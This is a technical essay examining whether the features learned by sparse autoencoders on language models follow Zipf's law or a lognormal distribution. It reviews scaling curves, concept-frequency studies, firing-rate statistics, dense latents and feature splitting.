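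Suppose the natural logarithm of importance has a standard deviation of 2, so that a feature one standard deviation above the median is about 7 times as important as the median feature. Covering the most important features first gives the following errors, as a share of total importance.

| Share of features covered | Uncaptured importance | Average exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
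| 0.01% | 0.96 | |
| 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The exponent roughly triples with each tenfold increase in dictionary size. Even without a Zipfian tail, if the subject model had 100 million such features, the average exponent for dictionaries from 100,000 to 1 million latents would be 0.14, close to the 0.16 for GPT-4.

On logarithmic axes, the error curve gets steeper as n grows if feature frequencies are lognormal, or if they are Zipfian and the list of features is finite. For example, a Zipfian list with α = 0.16 and a billion equally strong features would give a local exponent of 0.24 at a million latents. The measured GPT-4 curve gets flatter, as a curve with an error floor does, so neither a lognormal population nor a finite Zipfian list can explain it without a floor.

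But the two kinds of bending can cancel once we allow a floor. To imitate the GPT-4 law at k = 32, I chose a lognormal population of 3.2 billion features with a standard deviation of 5, and a floor of 0.318. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Dictionary size | GPT-4 law: power law above a floor of 0.199 | Lognormal population above a floor of 0.318 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^15 (33,000) | 0.474 | 0.474 |
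| 2^18 (262,000) | 0.395 | 0.392 |
| 2^20 (1 million) | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 2^22 (4 million) | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| 2^24 (17 million) | 0.299 | 0.323 |

The curves differ by less than 1% for dictionaries of 2^15 to 2^20 latents, but by about 3% at 2^22 and 8% at 2^24.

The range of n needed to distinguish a Zipfian population from a lognormal one therefore depends on what we know about the floor. Without a floor, the lognormal population with a standard deviation of 2 would be easy to identify. Over a tenfold range, from 0.1% to 1% of features, its error at the midpoint is about 4% above a straight line between the two ends on logarithmic axes. Over a hundredfold range, from 0.1% to 10%, it is about 39% above the line.

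If the error floor is unknown and the population is broader, telling a Zipfian population from a lognormal one would require converged dictionaries from about 2^15 to 2^24 latents, a 512-fold range. Gao and colleagues measured how the number of tokens needed for convergence grows with the number of latents on GPT-4. At that rate, the largest dictionary would need about six times as many tokens as one with 2^20 latents. They trained an autoencoder with 2^24 latents, but not to convergence, so a higher error at that size could come from either undertraining or a lognormal population.

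## Do larger dictionaries find concepts in order of frequency?

Reconstruction error lumps all features together, so we can't use it to determine which ones a dictionary has captured. A more direct approach is to pick some concepts, estimate how often each occurs in text, and check whether dictionaries of different sizes contain a latent for it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model, and found that larger dictionaries contain latents for rarer concepts.

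### The concept-frequency study

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, using an L1 penalty, on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They wanted concepts that vary widely in frequency and that a single unambiguous word can express.

To estimate those frequencies, they took text resembling the autoencoders' training data and searched for each name with a space on either side. This count is crude. As they point out, it produces false positives for words like "lead", which is a verb as well as a metal. It also misses any name followed by a comma or full stop.

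They tested for a matching latent in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token.
2. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each of those latents fires on.
3. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part.

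An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists in general would fail for Feynman, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

The chance of finding a latent for a concept rose with the concept's frequency, following an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic frequency scale. In each dictionary, this chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The threshold was similar across the four categories.

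| Latents trained | Share alive | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 98% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 65% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 35% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves roughly coincided.

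If a dictionary learned concepts strictly in order of frequency, and the frequency estimates were exact, the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at a single frequency. The actual curve rises gradually, which could be due to errors in the word counts, chance in training, or differences in how strongly Sonnet represents concepts of the same frequency. The last explanation would fit the theory that dictionaries favour important features and not just common ones.

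It is also unclear whether a feature is missing because of the autoencoder's training data or Sonnet's. The two datasets closely resembled each other, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. A larger dictionary with more training could find the missing feature for a rare element if the autoencoder had too few examples, but not if Sonnet never formed that feature.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that an autoencoder's training data affects which latents it learns. They trained autoencoders on five different collections of text while keeping the subject model fixed, and autoencoders trained on any two collections shared 26 to 59% of their latents. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, since autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values also learn different latents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the same idea to propose training specialised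 autoencoders for particular subject areas instead of continuing to enlarge a general one.

### What the threshold implies about the tail

Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law in a footnote they call speculative. If every alive latent matches one feature, and a dictionary with n alive latents contains the n most common features, the threshold is the frequency of the n-th feature. A threshold proportional to 1/n then gives a rank exponent of s = 1.

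This would be a more direct measurement than the loss exponent, but it isn't precise enough to determine α. The largest dictionary had only about 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest. If s were 1.16 instead of 1, the rescaled curves would be misaligned by a factor of about 1.5, which would be easy to miss with such crude word counts, though the factor of 3.4 expected for s = 1.5 would be much harder to miss. So on these assumptions the results favour s near 1, but they can't distinguish α = 0, where the total frequency of an infinite list diverges, from α = 0.16.

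The count of alive latents is also least reliable for the largest dictionary. Under the same 10-million-token test that Gao and colleagues used, a working latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being counted as dead. Whether latents that fire at about the threshold frequency are counted as alive therefore depends on the sample size.

A bigger problem is that one latent may not correspond to one feature. If a larger dictionary only split existing latents into narrower ones and kept the same number active on each token, the average firing rate would also fall as 1/n. The threshold might then fall the same way without requiring any particular distribution of feature frequencies.

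Autoencoders can find common features first even when feature frequencies don't follow a Zipfian distribution. In the more realistic of its two artificial datasets, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* drew feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, so frequency falls exponentially with rank, not as a power law. All four autoencoder designs still recovered mainly the most common features, and the best design recovered 43% of all features.

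We can't use the concepts in the Sonnet study to estimate how many concepts occur at each frequency, because the researchers picked them by hand to cover a range of frequencies. The curve gives only the chance of finding a concept at each frequency.

A concept's frequency in text may also differ from the frequency of its feature. Templeton and colleagues found latents for countries that fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name. A search for the name would miss many of these occurrences, and the proportion missed could vary between concepts. Many other latents, such as one for errors in code, have no single name to search for.

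Extrapolating the threshold, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents, about 80 times as many as their largest has, to include one specific to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They also expect the training data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, assuming that each feature must appear a fixed number of times during training.

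In experiments on Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of distinct tokens needed to train an autoencoder grew roughly in proportion to its number of latents. They varied the number of distinct tokens and repeated them to keep the total amount of training fixed. With the largest amount of training, reconstruction stopped improving noticeably at 20 to 40 million distinct tokens for 16,000 latents and at 160 to 320 million for 128,000. Repeating tokens can't supply a feature that the data lacks. If occurrences are independent, a feature that occurs on average once in 12 million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 12 million. However, they used explained variance to judge whether there was enough data, and explained variance would hardly change if the autoencoder missed a few very rare features.

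### London boroughs and San Francisco coffee shops

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had extracted. The true coverage might be somewhat higher, since their test would miss a borough's latent if it were only the sixth most active.

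In Anthropic's research updates for July 2024, Chris Olah, a co-author of the Sonnet study, took this reasoning much further. His argument can be laid out as follows:

1. A dictionary with 13 million features includes some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods.
2. Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street intersections.
3. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks.
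4. The model has a separate feature for each one it knows about.
5. The ratio in San Francisco is a fair guide to the dictionary as a whole.

It follows that the model has at least 100 times as many features, or more than 1.3 billion. Olah compares the features that are too rare to extract with dark matter, and suggests that they might be the vast majority. He leaves the last two premises implicit.

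The fourth premise is the most important. We can check what a model knows by asking it questions, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model has a dedicated feature for the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. A small number of features could specify many concepts this way, since 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs. A model could represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its type of business and parts of its name.

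To recall an arbitrary fact about a particular shop, such as the owner's name, a model needs some internal state that singles out that shop, because general knowledge about cafés isn't enough. This supports Olah's view, but the state could be a distinctive combination of common features, or it could arise at a layer other than the one the autoencoder was trained on.

The fifth premise is also doubtful. Places contain many smaller places, but a latent for a position in a list has no obvious set of rarer, related latents. If only a tenth of the dictionary expanded 100-fold and the rest stayed the same, the whole dictionary would grow about 11-fold.

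Commenters on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review of the Sonnet study, tried to estimate the total number of features from storage capacity. One suggested that the number of things a model can store is proportional to the square of its activation dimension, which gives 67 million if Sonnet has about 8,200 dimensions. Another estimate assumed 6 billion bits of memorised information and 12 bits per feature, which gives 500 million. Sonnet's size isn't public, so both figures rest on guesses. They also measure stored knowledge, so treating them as feature counts requires the same assumption about how knowledge maps to features.

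Sonnet plausibly has many features that the largest dictionary missed, but Olah's argument doesn't establish how many. Even if there were 100 times as many, we couldn't estimate s without knowing how much rarer they are.

### Tests on other models

The concept-frequency study doesn't appear to have a published replication on an open model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduces some of the basic Sonnet results on Llama 3.1 8B, but it uses only one dictionary size, about 32,000 latents per layer, so it can't test whether the threshold falls as dictionaries grow.

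Peng and colleagues tested a related prediction on two text-embedding models. If larger dictionaries extend the list of common features found by smaller ones, most latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, the largest of which was 131,072. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply replace the latents found by smaller ones.

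A less systematic check on Sonnet gave a worse result. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for counterparts to 22 safety-related latents from the smallest dictionary and found only 7 in the largest. But the check covered only latents that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and one commenter was 80% confident that searching the full dictionary would reveal more counterparts.

Latents can match a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes of bird photographs. One very rare attribute, purple underparts, had no dedicated latent, as we would expect. However, matching scores also rose steadily with dictionary size for an untrained autoencoder, because more latents give more opportunities for a chance match. Such matches are less likely in the Sonnet study because it considered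 only five latents per concept and a person judged the explanations.

### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can pass the presence test and still not fire on most instances of its concept. Its sensitivity is the fraction of instances on which it fires. Turner, Jermyn and Batson measured sensitivity in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, using latents that the Sonnet study had highlighted for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to each concept, then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the relevant ones.

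Mostly it didn't. For example, the latent for tourist attractions was silent throughout a passage about Angkor Wat. Other latents often covered the gaps, including one that fired close to the word "brain" where the brain-sciences latent was inactive. (The Golden Gate Bridge, a fourth concept, was too rare in the snippets to test.)

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later found much higher sensitivity than Anthropic had, using a narrower test. They tested each latent on new texts that a language model wrote to resemble those on which the latent already fires. On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for 1 million. These figures may be higher than Anthropic's because a latent can respond reliably to its own narrow pattern while missing most of the broader concept that people name it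 after.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in GPT-2 stay active when the text is paraphrased. For their rarer latents, this sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points as the active budget k rose from 32 to 128, but varied by only about 2 points across dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 12,288. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in wider dictionaries and rose when more latents could be active. The two studies used different autoencoder designs, sizes and tests, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

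The latents that Huang and colleagues call "rare" fire on 0.5 to 5% of activations, and Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 usable examples in 2 million tokens, so neither study covers the rare concepts at issue here.

This gap matters for measuring s because a latent's firing rate depends on its sensitivity as well as on how often the feature occurs. If feature frequencies followed Zipf's law with s = 1 but sensitivity halved with every tenfold increase in rank, fitting the latents' firing rates would give s = 1.3, even if the latents never fired by mistake. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and firing rate among the latents they tested, but we don't know whether this holds for rarer features.

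## Do the firing rates of learned latents follow Zipf's law?

Nobody has a list of a model's features, but researchers can count how often each latent in an autoencoder fires. If every latent matched one feature, these counts would show how often each feature occurs, without any theory of error curves. Researchers have published counts for GPT-2, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and a text-retrieval model. They describe the results as Zipfian, nearly Zipfian or lognormal, and report rank exponents from 0.57 to 1.20. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they plotted the counts and which latents they included.

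### What the studies found

Gao and colleagues counted how often each latent fired over 15 million tokens and plotted a histogram of the log firing rates. The histogram was roughly bell-shaped, so the rates are roughly lognormal.

Under Zipf's law with s = 1, ten times as many latents should have rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The histogram should therefore keep rising towards the rare end and stop abruptly at the rarest latent, whereas a bell curve peaks at a typical rate and falls off on both sides.

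Gao and colleagues say their histogram of log importance looks "a bit more like" a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on each side, but they don't report a fit. On the upper side, an exponential fall in log importance is a power law in importance. If this description is right, the more important half of the latents would follow Zipf's law, and the less important half would drop below it. This is more favorable to the Zipfian theory than the firing rates are, because the ideal error curve depends on importance.

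In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Hans Peter and Anders Søgaard trained three TopK autoencoders on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. They ranked the latents instead of drawing a histogram, and fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes.

| Quantity | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
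| Mean squared activation (importance) | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Both quantities were close to a power law for latents in the middle of the ranking and fell more steeply among the rarest or least important. Peter and Søgaard consider this strong evidence for what they call the dictionary power law hypothesis. However, they counted over only 100,000 tokens. Many rare latents would never fire in a sample that small, and zero has no logarithm, so their data can't show much about the tail.

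Michaud and colleagues found shallower slopes on Gemma Scope autoencoders. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of 32,000. Taken as values of s, these slopes would make α negative. They doubt that latents match features one to one, and they discuss the frequencies of the features themselves with the caveat "assuming it's even a power law".

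The best fit to Zipf's law comes from autoencoders that Gao and colleagues released. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Kola Ayonrinde fitted their firing rates with a Zipf curve that has an added offset:

firing rate ∝ 1 / (i + offset)^s

He found s ≈ 1.0 and an offset of about 6.8 for activations the size of GPT-2 small's. The offset flattens the curve among the first few ranks and hardly matters after rank 100. The R² was 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents fired noticeably less than the curve predicts.

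One team described the firing rates in its own autoencoders as lognormal, and another researcher described those in autoencoders from the same team as Zipfian. Both descriptions can be fair, because a histogram and a rank plot emphasise different latents. A histogram gives every latent equal weight. In a rank plot of 32,768 latents with a logarithmic rank axis, the first 181 take up half the width and the rarer half of the dictionary takes up only the last 7%. A shortage of rare latents is therefore obvious in the histogram but easy to dismiss in the rank plot, where it appears as a droop at the end.

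In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on dense retrievers, which turn text into vectors so that a search engine can match queries to passages. They then treated each latent as if it were a word in BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. For the two retrievers that normally use a single vector per passage, this worked about as well as the retriever's own scoring, or better.

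To explain why, they plotted how often one of these retrievers' latents occur across MS MARCO, a large collection of search passages. They call the distribution Zipfian but "not a perfect fit". The most common latents occur almost everywhere, and after them the curve is shallower than the one for ordinary words. If they counted passages rather than tokens, as BM25 does, that alone would help flatten the top of the curve. A latent that fires on 5% of tokens would appear in about 99% of 100-token passages if its firings were independent, so one that fires on 20% of tokens could hardly appear in more. They compared the curves by eye and fitted no exponent, so the plot shows that the distribution is skewed but not much about its tail. Good search results don't show that the distribution is Zipfian either, since a formula that gives rarer terms more weight could presumably work with many skewed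 distributions.

### One lognormal curve can produce several slopes

The slopes for Gemma 2 differ by a factor of two, but they don't necessarily conflict. If firing rates are lognormal, the ranking curve bends throughout, so its slope depends on where we measure it.

If the natural logarithm of the firing rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the local slope is about 0.37σ at the top 1% of latents, 0.57σ at the top 10%, 1.25σ at the median and 5.1σ at 90% of the way down the ranking. Ranks 100 to 10,000 reach 61% of the way down a dictionary of 16,384 latents but only 31% of the way down one of 32,768, so the larger dictionary should have a shallower slope over those ranks.

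We can set σ to 1.22 so that the curve matches the first measurement by Michaud and colleagues, then check what values it gives for the other measurements.

| Measurement | Reported | Lognormal with σ = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, 16,000 latents, ranks 100 to 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 (matched) |
| Michaud and colleagues, 32,000 latents, ranks 100 to 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, line through all ranks | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.10 |
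| R² of that line | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.82 |

(The third row assumes that Peter and Søgaard fitted each line to the whole ranking, which their fairly low R² values suggest.)

The agreement is partly luck, because the two groups used different autoencoder designs and probably different layers and sparsities. Still, a power law with a fixed exponent would give the same slope in the first three rows, but the reported slopes clearly differ. A lognormal also explains the steep fall that Peter and Søgaard saw in the tail.

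R² is a poor test of Zipf's law because a straight line through the ranking of a perfectly lognormal population has an R² of about 0.82, whatever the value of σ (last row). Peter and Søgaard's values for importance fall on both sides of 0.82, and their values for firing rate are only slightly higher.

Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 is harder to dismiss. On a log-log plot, a straight line fitted to ranks 100 to 20,000 of a lognormal dictionary with 32,768 latents would have an R² of about 0.96. If he also computed his R² on logarithms, and his dictionary was about that size, the middle of his distribution is straighter than a lognormal. In a larger dictionary, those ranks would cover a smaller share of the latents, so a lognormal would look straighter too. Either way, the line fits poorly among the rarest latents, which matter most for a Zipfian tail.

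### Imposing a Zipfian distribution

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active latents for each token. Ayonrinde also tested the reverse, a design called Feature Choice in which each latent fires on a fixed number of tokens per batch, the ones where it responds most strongly. The researcher therefore sets every latent's firing rate in advance.

He compared two ways of allocating tokens to latents on GPT-2 small. The uniform allocation gave every latent the same number of tokens, while the Zipfian one gave the latent at rank i a number proportional to 1/(i + offset), with the exponent s fixed at 1 for simplicity. The Zipfian allocation beat the uniform one by more than 10% on loss recovered, the share of the language model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

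This is good evidence against equal firing rates, but the uniform allocation is a very weak baseline. At Ayonrinde's average firing rate of 0.8%, it makes every latent fire on about 12 of the 1,536 tokens in each batch. A latent for Arabic script would have to fire about 12 times in a batch with no Arabic, while a latent for something present on a third of tokens would miss almost all of its occurrences. Any allocation that lets common latents fire more often should avoid the worst of these errors. Ayonrinde doesn't report results for a lognormal allocation or for other exponents, so we can't tell whether Zipf's law is the best choice or whether other unequal allocations would work as well.

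He also chose the allocation's form after fitting the firing rates of earlier autoencoders. In his method, Feature Choice is the final stage of training and follows a stage in which latents compete freely for tokens. Latents that have already learned to fire at unequal rates would do better under an allocation that resembles those rates. So the experiment may have tested whether autoencoders work best with roughly the firing rates they would have learned anyway.

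It also doesn't extend to very low frequencies. With 6,144 latents, an average firing rate of 0.8% and his fitted offset, the least active latent fires on about 1 token in 840, whereas the threshold frequencies in the Claude 3 Sonnet study were 1 in a million or lower.

### How training shapes the tail

Some regularities in firing rates are not evidence about the subject model. In a TopK autoencoder, exactly k latents fire on every token, so the firing rates must add up to k, and the average rate is k divided by the number of latents. With k = 32, going from 32,768 latents to 65,536 lowers the average from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,048. Gao and colleagues found that the most common firing rate falls as the dictionary grows, and note that this is expected. Splitting existing latents would be enough to cause this fall, as with the threshold in the Sonnet study.

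The most common latents can't follow Zipf's law exactly, just as the most common features can't. If 32,768 latents followed it exactly with s = 1 and k = 32, the first latent would have an impossible firing rate of 290%. Ayonrinde's offset reduces this to 49%. The dispute is therefore about whether the law holds for latents in the middle and tail of the distribution.

The main problem with rare latents is too little training, because the reconstruction loss adjusts a latent only on tokens where it fires. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens would have learned from about 50, while one that fires on 1% of tokens would have learned from 500,000. A latent with so little training may fail to recognise its feature, fire even less, and eventually die. Ayonrinde explains the shortfall beyond rank 20,000 this way. He calls a latent "dying"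 if it is among the least active 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts.

Under that definition, any latent that fires less often than the Zipf curve predicts counts as a training fault. If the true distribution is lognormal, the same latents are firing at the expected rates. He adds a loss term that trains dying latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the autoencoder missed, which should push their rates up towards the curve. An autoencoder trained this way would be poor evidence for Zipf's law, because the training itself favours a Zipf distribution.

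Gao and colleagues intervene at a lower firing rate, treating a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. An extra loss term then trains the most responsive dead latents, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct the leftover error. Any latent that fires much less than once in 10 million tokens will keep triggering this extra training. They describe 1 in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum" firing rate, though the extra term has a small weight and some latents may stay below that rate.

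Gao and colleagues found that without these interventions, up to 90% of latents died in an autoencoder with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. With them, only 7% died even in their largest autoencoder. The number of latents in the far tail clearly depends on how the autoencoder is trained. So the left side of their bell curve could reflect a real scarcity of rare features, undertrained latents that died, or revived latents that moved to higher rates. Their sample also contains few firings from latents in that range, since a latent at the minimum rate has a 22% chance of not firing once in 15 million tokens.

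Training could produce Zipf-like firing rates even if the features' own frequencies don't follow Zipf's law. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to respond strongly at the start receive the most training, become more useful, and then fire more often still. Economists and network scientists have used similar rich-get-richer processes to explain other power laws. A direct test would be to train autoencoders on artificial data in which every feature is equally common, then check whether the latents fire at unequal rates.

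### Ultra-rare and dense latents

The histograms of some early autoencoders, including those Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model, had a second peak at much lower firing rates than the main one. This peak initially looks like direct evidence of a large population of rare features.

Many of the latents that fire least often are probably near-duplicates rather than separate rare features. In one early sparse autoencoder, about 60% of latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, but nearly all of their encoders pointed in the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Removing them made almost no difference to reconstruction, and they had no obvious meaning. If thousands of latents detect almost the same thing, counting each as a rare feature would badly exaggerate the tail of the distribution. Their cause is unclear. They may be latents on their way to dying,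 but a second training run from a different random start found the same shared direction, which suggests that something in the subject model contributes.

Gao and colleagues found no second peak in their autoencoders. They don't say why, but their methods for keeping latents alive and their lack of an L1 penalty are plausible reasons.

At the other end are dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these are faults too, since an autoencoder is supposed to be sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B:

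1. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the last part of the network and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed from the activations the whole subspace that those latents span.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents instead led the autoencoder to learn dense latents again. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. This is strong evidence that the subject model's activations contain something that is active much of the time.

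Sun and colleagues also worked out what some dense latents do. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context. Others respond to nouns, verbs and other content words, promote next tokens that start with a particular letter, or help control how confident the model's prediction is. Gao and colleagues had already noticed similar latents in GPT-2 small. Their densest latent fires on about 40% of tokens and is more active later in the text, while the second densest fires on about 35% and is more active earlier.

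Even so, a dense latent doesn't always correspond to one frequent feature. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative and the autoencoder needs two of them to represent the positive and negative values of one quantity. That quantity can then take up two places in the ranking. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

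Dense latents also make up a large share of the latents active on each token. In the layer that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, 21 letter-related latents made up 20% of the dense ones, so there were about 105 dense latents. Together they must account for more than 10 active latents on an average token. Fitting the slope from rank 100 onward, as Michaud and colleagues did, excludes most dense latents, whereas fitting it through every rank includes them.

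### Testing a power law against a lognormal

A straight stretch on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law, and statisticians have better methods. The standard reference is *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009). For firing rates, their approach would work as follows:

1. Choose a lower cut-off, f_min, above which the rates look most like a power law, and ignore latents below it.
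2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood. If the rates above the cut-off are f₁ to f_m, the estimate of s is simply the average of ln(f_j / f_min).
3. Generate artificial data from the fitted law and check whether the real data deviate from it more than the artificial data do.
4. Fit a lognormal to the same latents and compare the likelihoods, to see which distribution makes the observed rates more probable.

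Passing the third step only shows that a power law is possible. The fourth step is essential here because a lognormal is the obvious alternative.

None of the studies above reports such a test. Gao and colleagues judged the shape from plots, as did Clavié and colleagues, while Michaud and colleagues measured a slope. Peter and Søgaard relied on R², as did Ayonrinde. This gap is surprising because many autoencoders are public and counting firings takes little compute compared with training them.

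The method would need some changes because its first step discards the small values, which here are the rare latents. That step makes sense in most applications, where the largest items are the interesting ones. A good fit above a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would show that common latents follow a power law, which is consistent with either view of the tail. The useful result would be the lowest cut-off at which a power law still fits.

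To push it lower, researchers should model the counts themselves instead of their logarithms, so that a latent with no firings still contributes information. They would also need much larger samples. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 million to within about 10% takes 100 firings, which requires a billion tokens, or more if the firings cluster in a few documents.

Even with a billion tokens, the test wouldn't show whether the distribution's shape comes from the subject model or the training method. To find out, researchers could train several autoencoders on the same activations, with the same n and k but different ways of reviving dead latents, and run the test on each. If the rare end of the distribution changed shape with the revival method, they couldn't attribute that shape to the subject model's features.

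## When features split, does the dictionary find rarer features or divide common ones?

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their best-known example is a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary has three base64 latents instead. One fires on letters, one on digits, and one on stretches that encode ASCII text.

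Each of the three base64 latents presumably fires less often than the original one, so a list of latents ranked by firing rate gets a longer tail. The subject model may have three distinct features that the smaller dictionary had too few latents to separate, or it may have one base64 feature that the larger dictionary cuts into convenient pieces. Only the first case would be evidence of rarer features. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

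A purely arbitrary cut has no obvious benefit, though. If base64 were a single direction with a fixed strength, extra latents would reduce neither the error nor the number of active latents. Splitting therefore suggests that the activations differ between the pieces, unless imperfect training divided them by accident. But a difference doesn't require a dedicated feature. A digit in base64 text might activate a base64 feature and a general digit feature, both fairly common, and one latent could cover the combination. (The pieces could also tile a feature that varies continuously, which has its own theory.)

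### One feature can become a thousand rare latents

Splitting could badly mislead us about how often features occur. Suppose a model has one feature, active on 1% of tokens, and the dictionary starts with one latent for it. Each time the dictionary doubles, every latent splits in two, with 70% of its firings going to one new latent and 30% to the other. After ten doublings, there are 1,024 latents for the same feature.

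| Times a latent got the 70% share | Number of such latents | Firing rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 8 | 45 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 5 | 252 | 1 in 245,000 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 17 million |

The rates run from about 3 × 10^(−4) down to 6 × 10^(−8). Each is 1% multiplied by ten factors of 0.7 or 0.3, so its logarithm is a sum of ten terms, and the histogram of log rates is roughly a bell curve. The rates are therefore close to lognormally distributed, like the measured firing rates. Their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.34, close to the 1.22 that roughly reproduced the slopes for Gemma 2.

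A rank plot would be just as misleading. Between ranks 10 and 300, the firing rate falls about 13-fold, which gives a rank exponent of 0.75. That is within the range researchers have reported for real dictionaries, even though this model has only one feature and no tail.

The 70% share is arbitrary, and the spread depends on it. If every latent split into equal halves, all 1,024 would fire about once in 100,000 tokens. The example also doesn't show that real dictionaries behave this way, so we need to know how many of the extra latents in a larger dictionary come from splitting.

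### Sorting new latents from refinements

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method for this called stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared them in pairs:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
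2. If the similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as new. Otherwise they classed it as a refinement of something the smaller dictionary already had.
3. They added the new latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time, then swapped groups of its old latents for the matching refinements.

The threshold comes from testing how adding a single latent to the smaller dictionary changes the error. Latents with a similarity below 0.7, which the paper calls "novel latents", tended to lower the error. More similar ones, which it calls "reconstruction latents", tended to raise it, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. For two Gemma Scope autoencoders, the threshold was lower, at 0.4.

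When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary (43%) were new. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, an earlier workshop paper, points out that the other 879 include latents already present in the smaller dictionary as well as products of splitting. If each of the original 768 kept its own counterpart, only 111 of the 768 extra latents could come from splitting. The true number is higher if some of the originals disappeared or merged, but at this size most of the added capacity seems to have gone to new directions.

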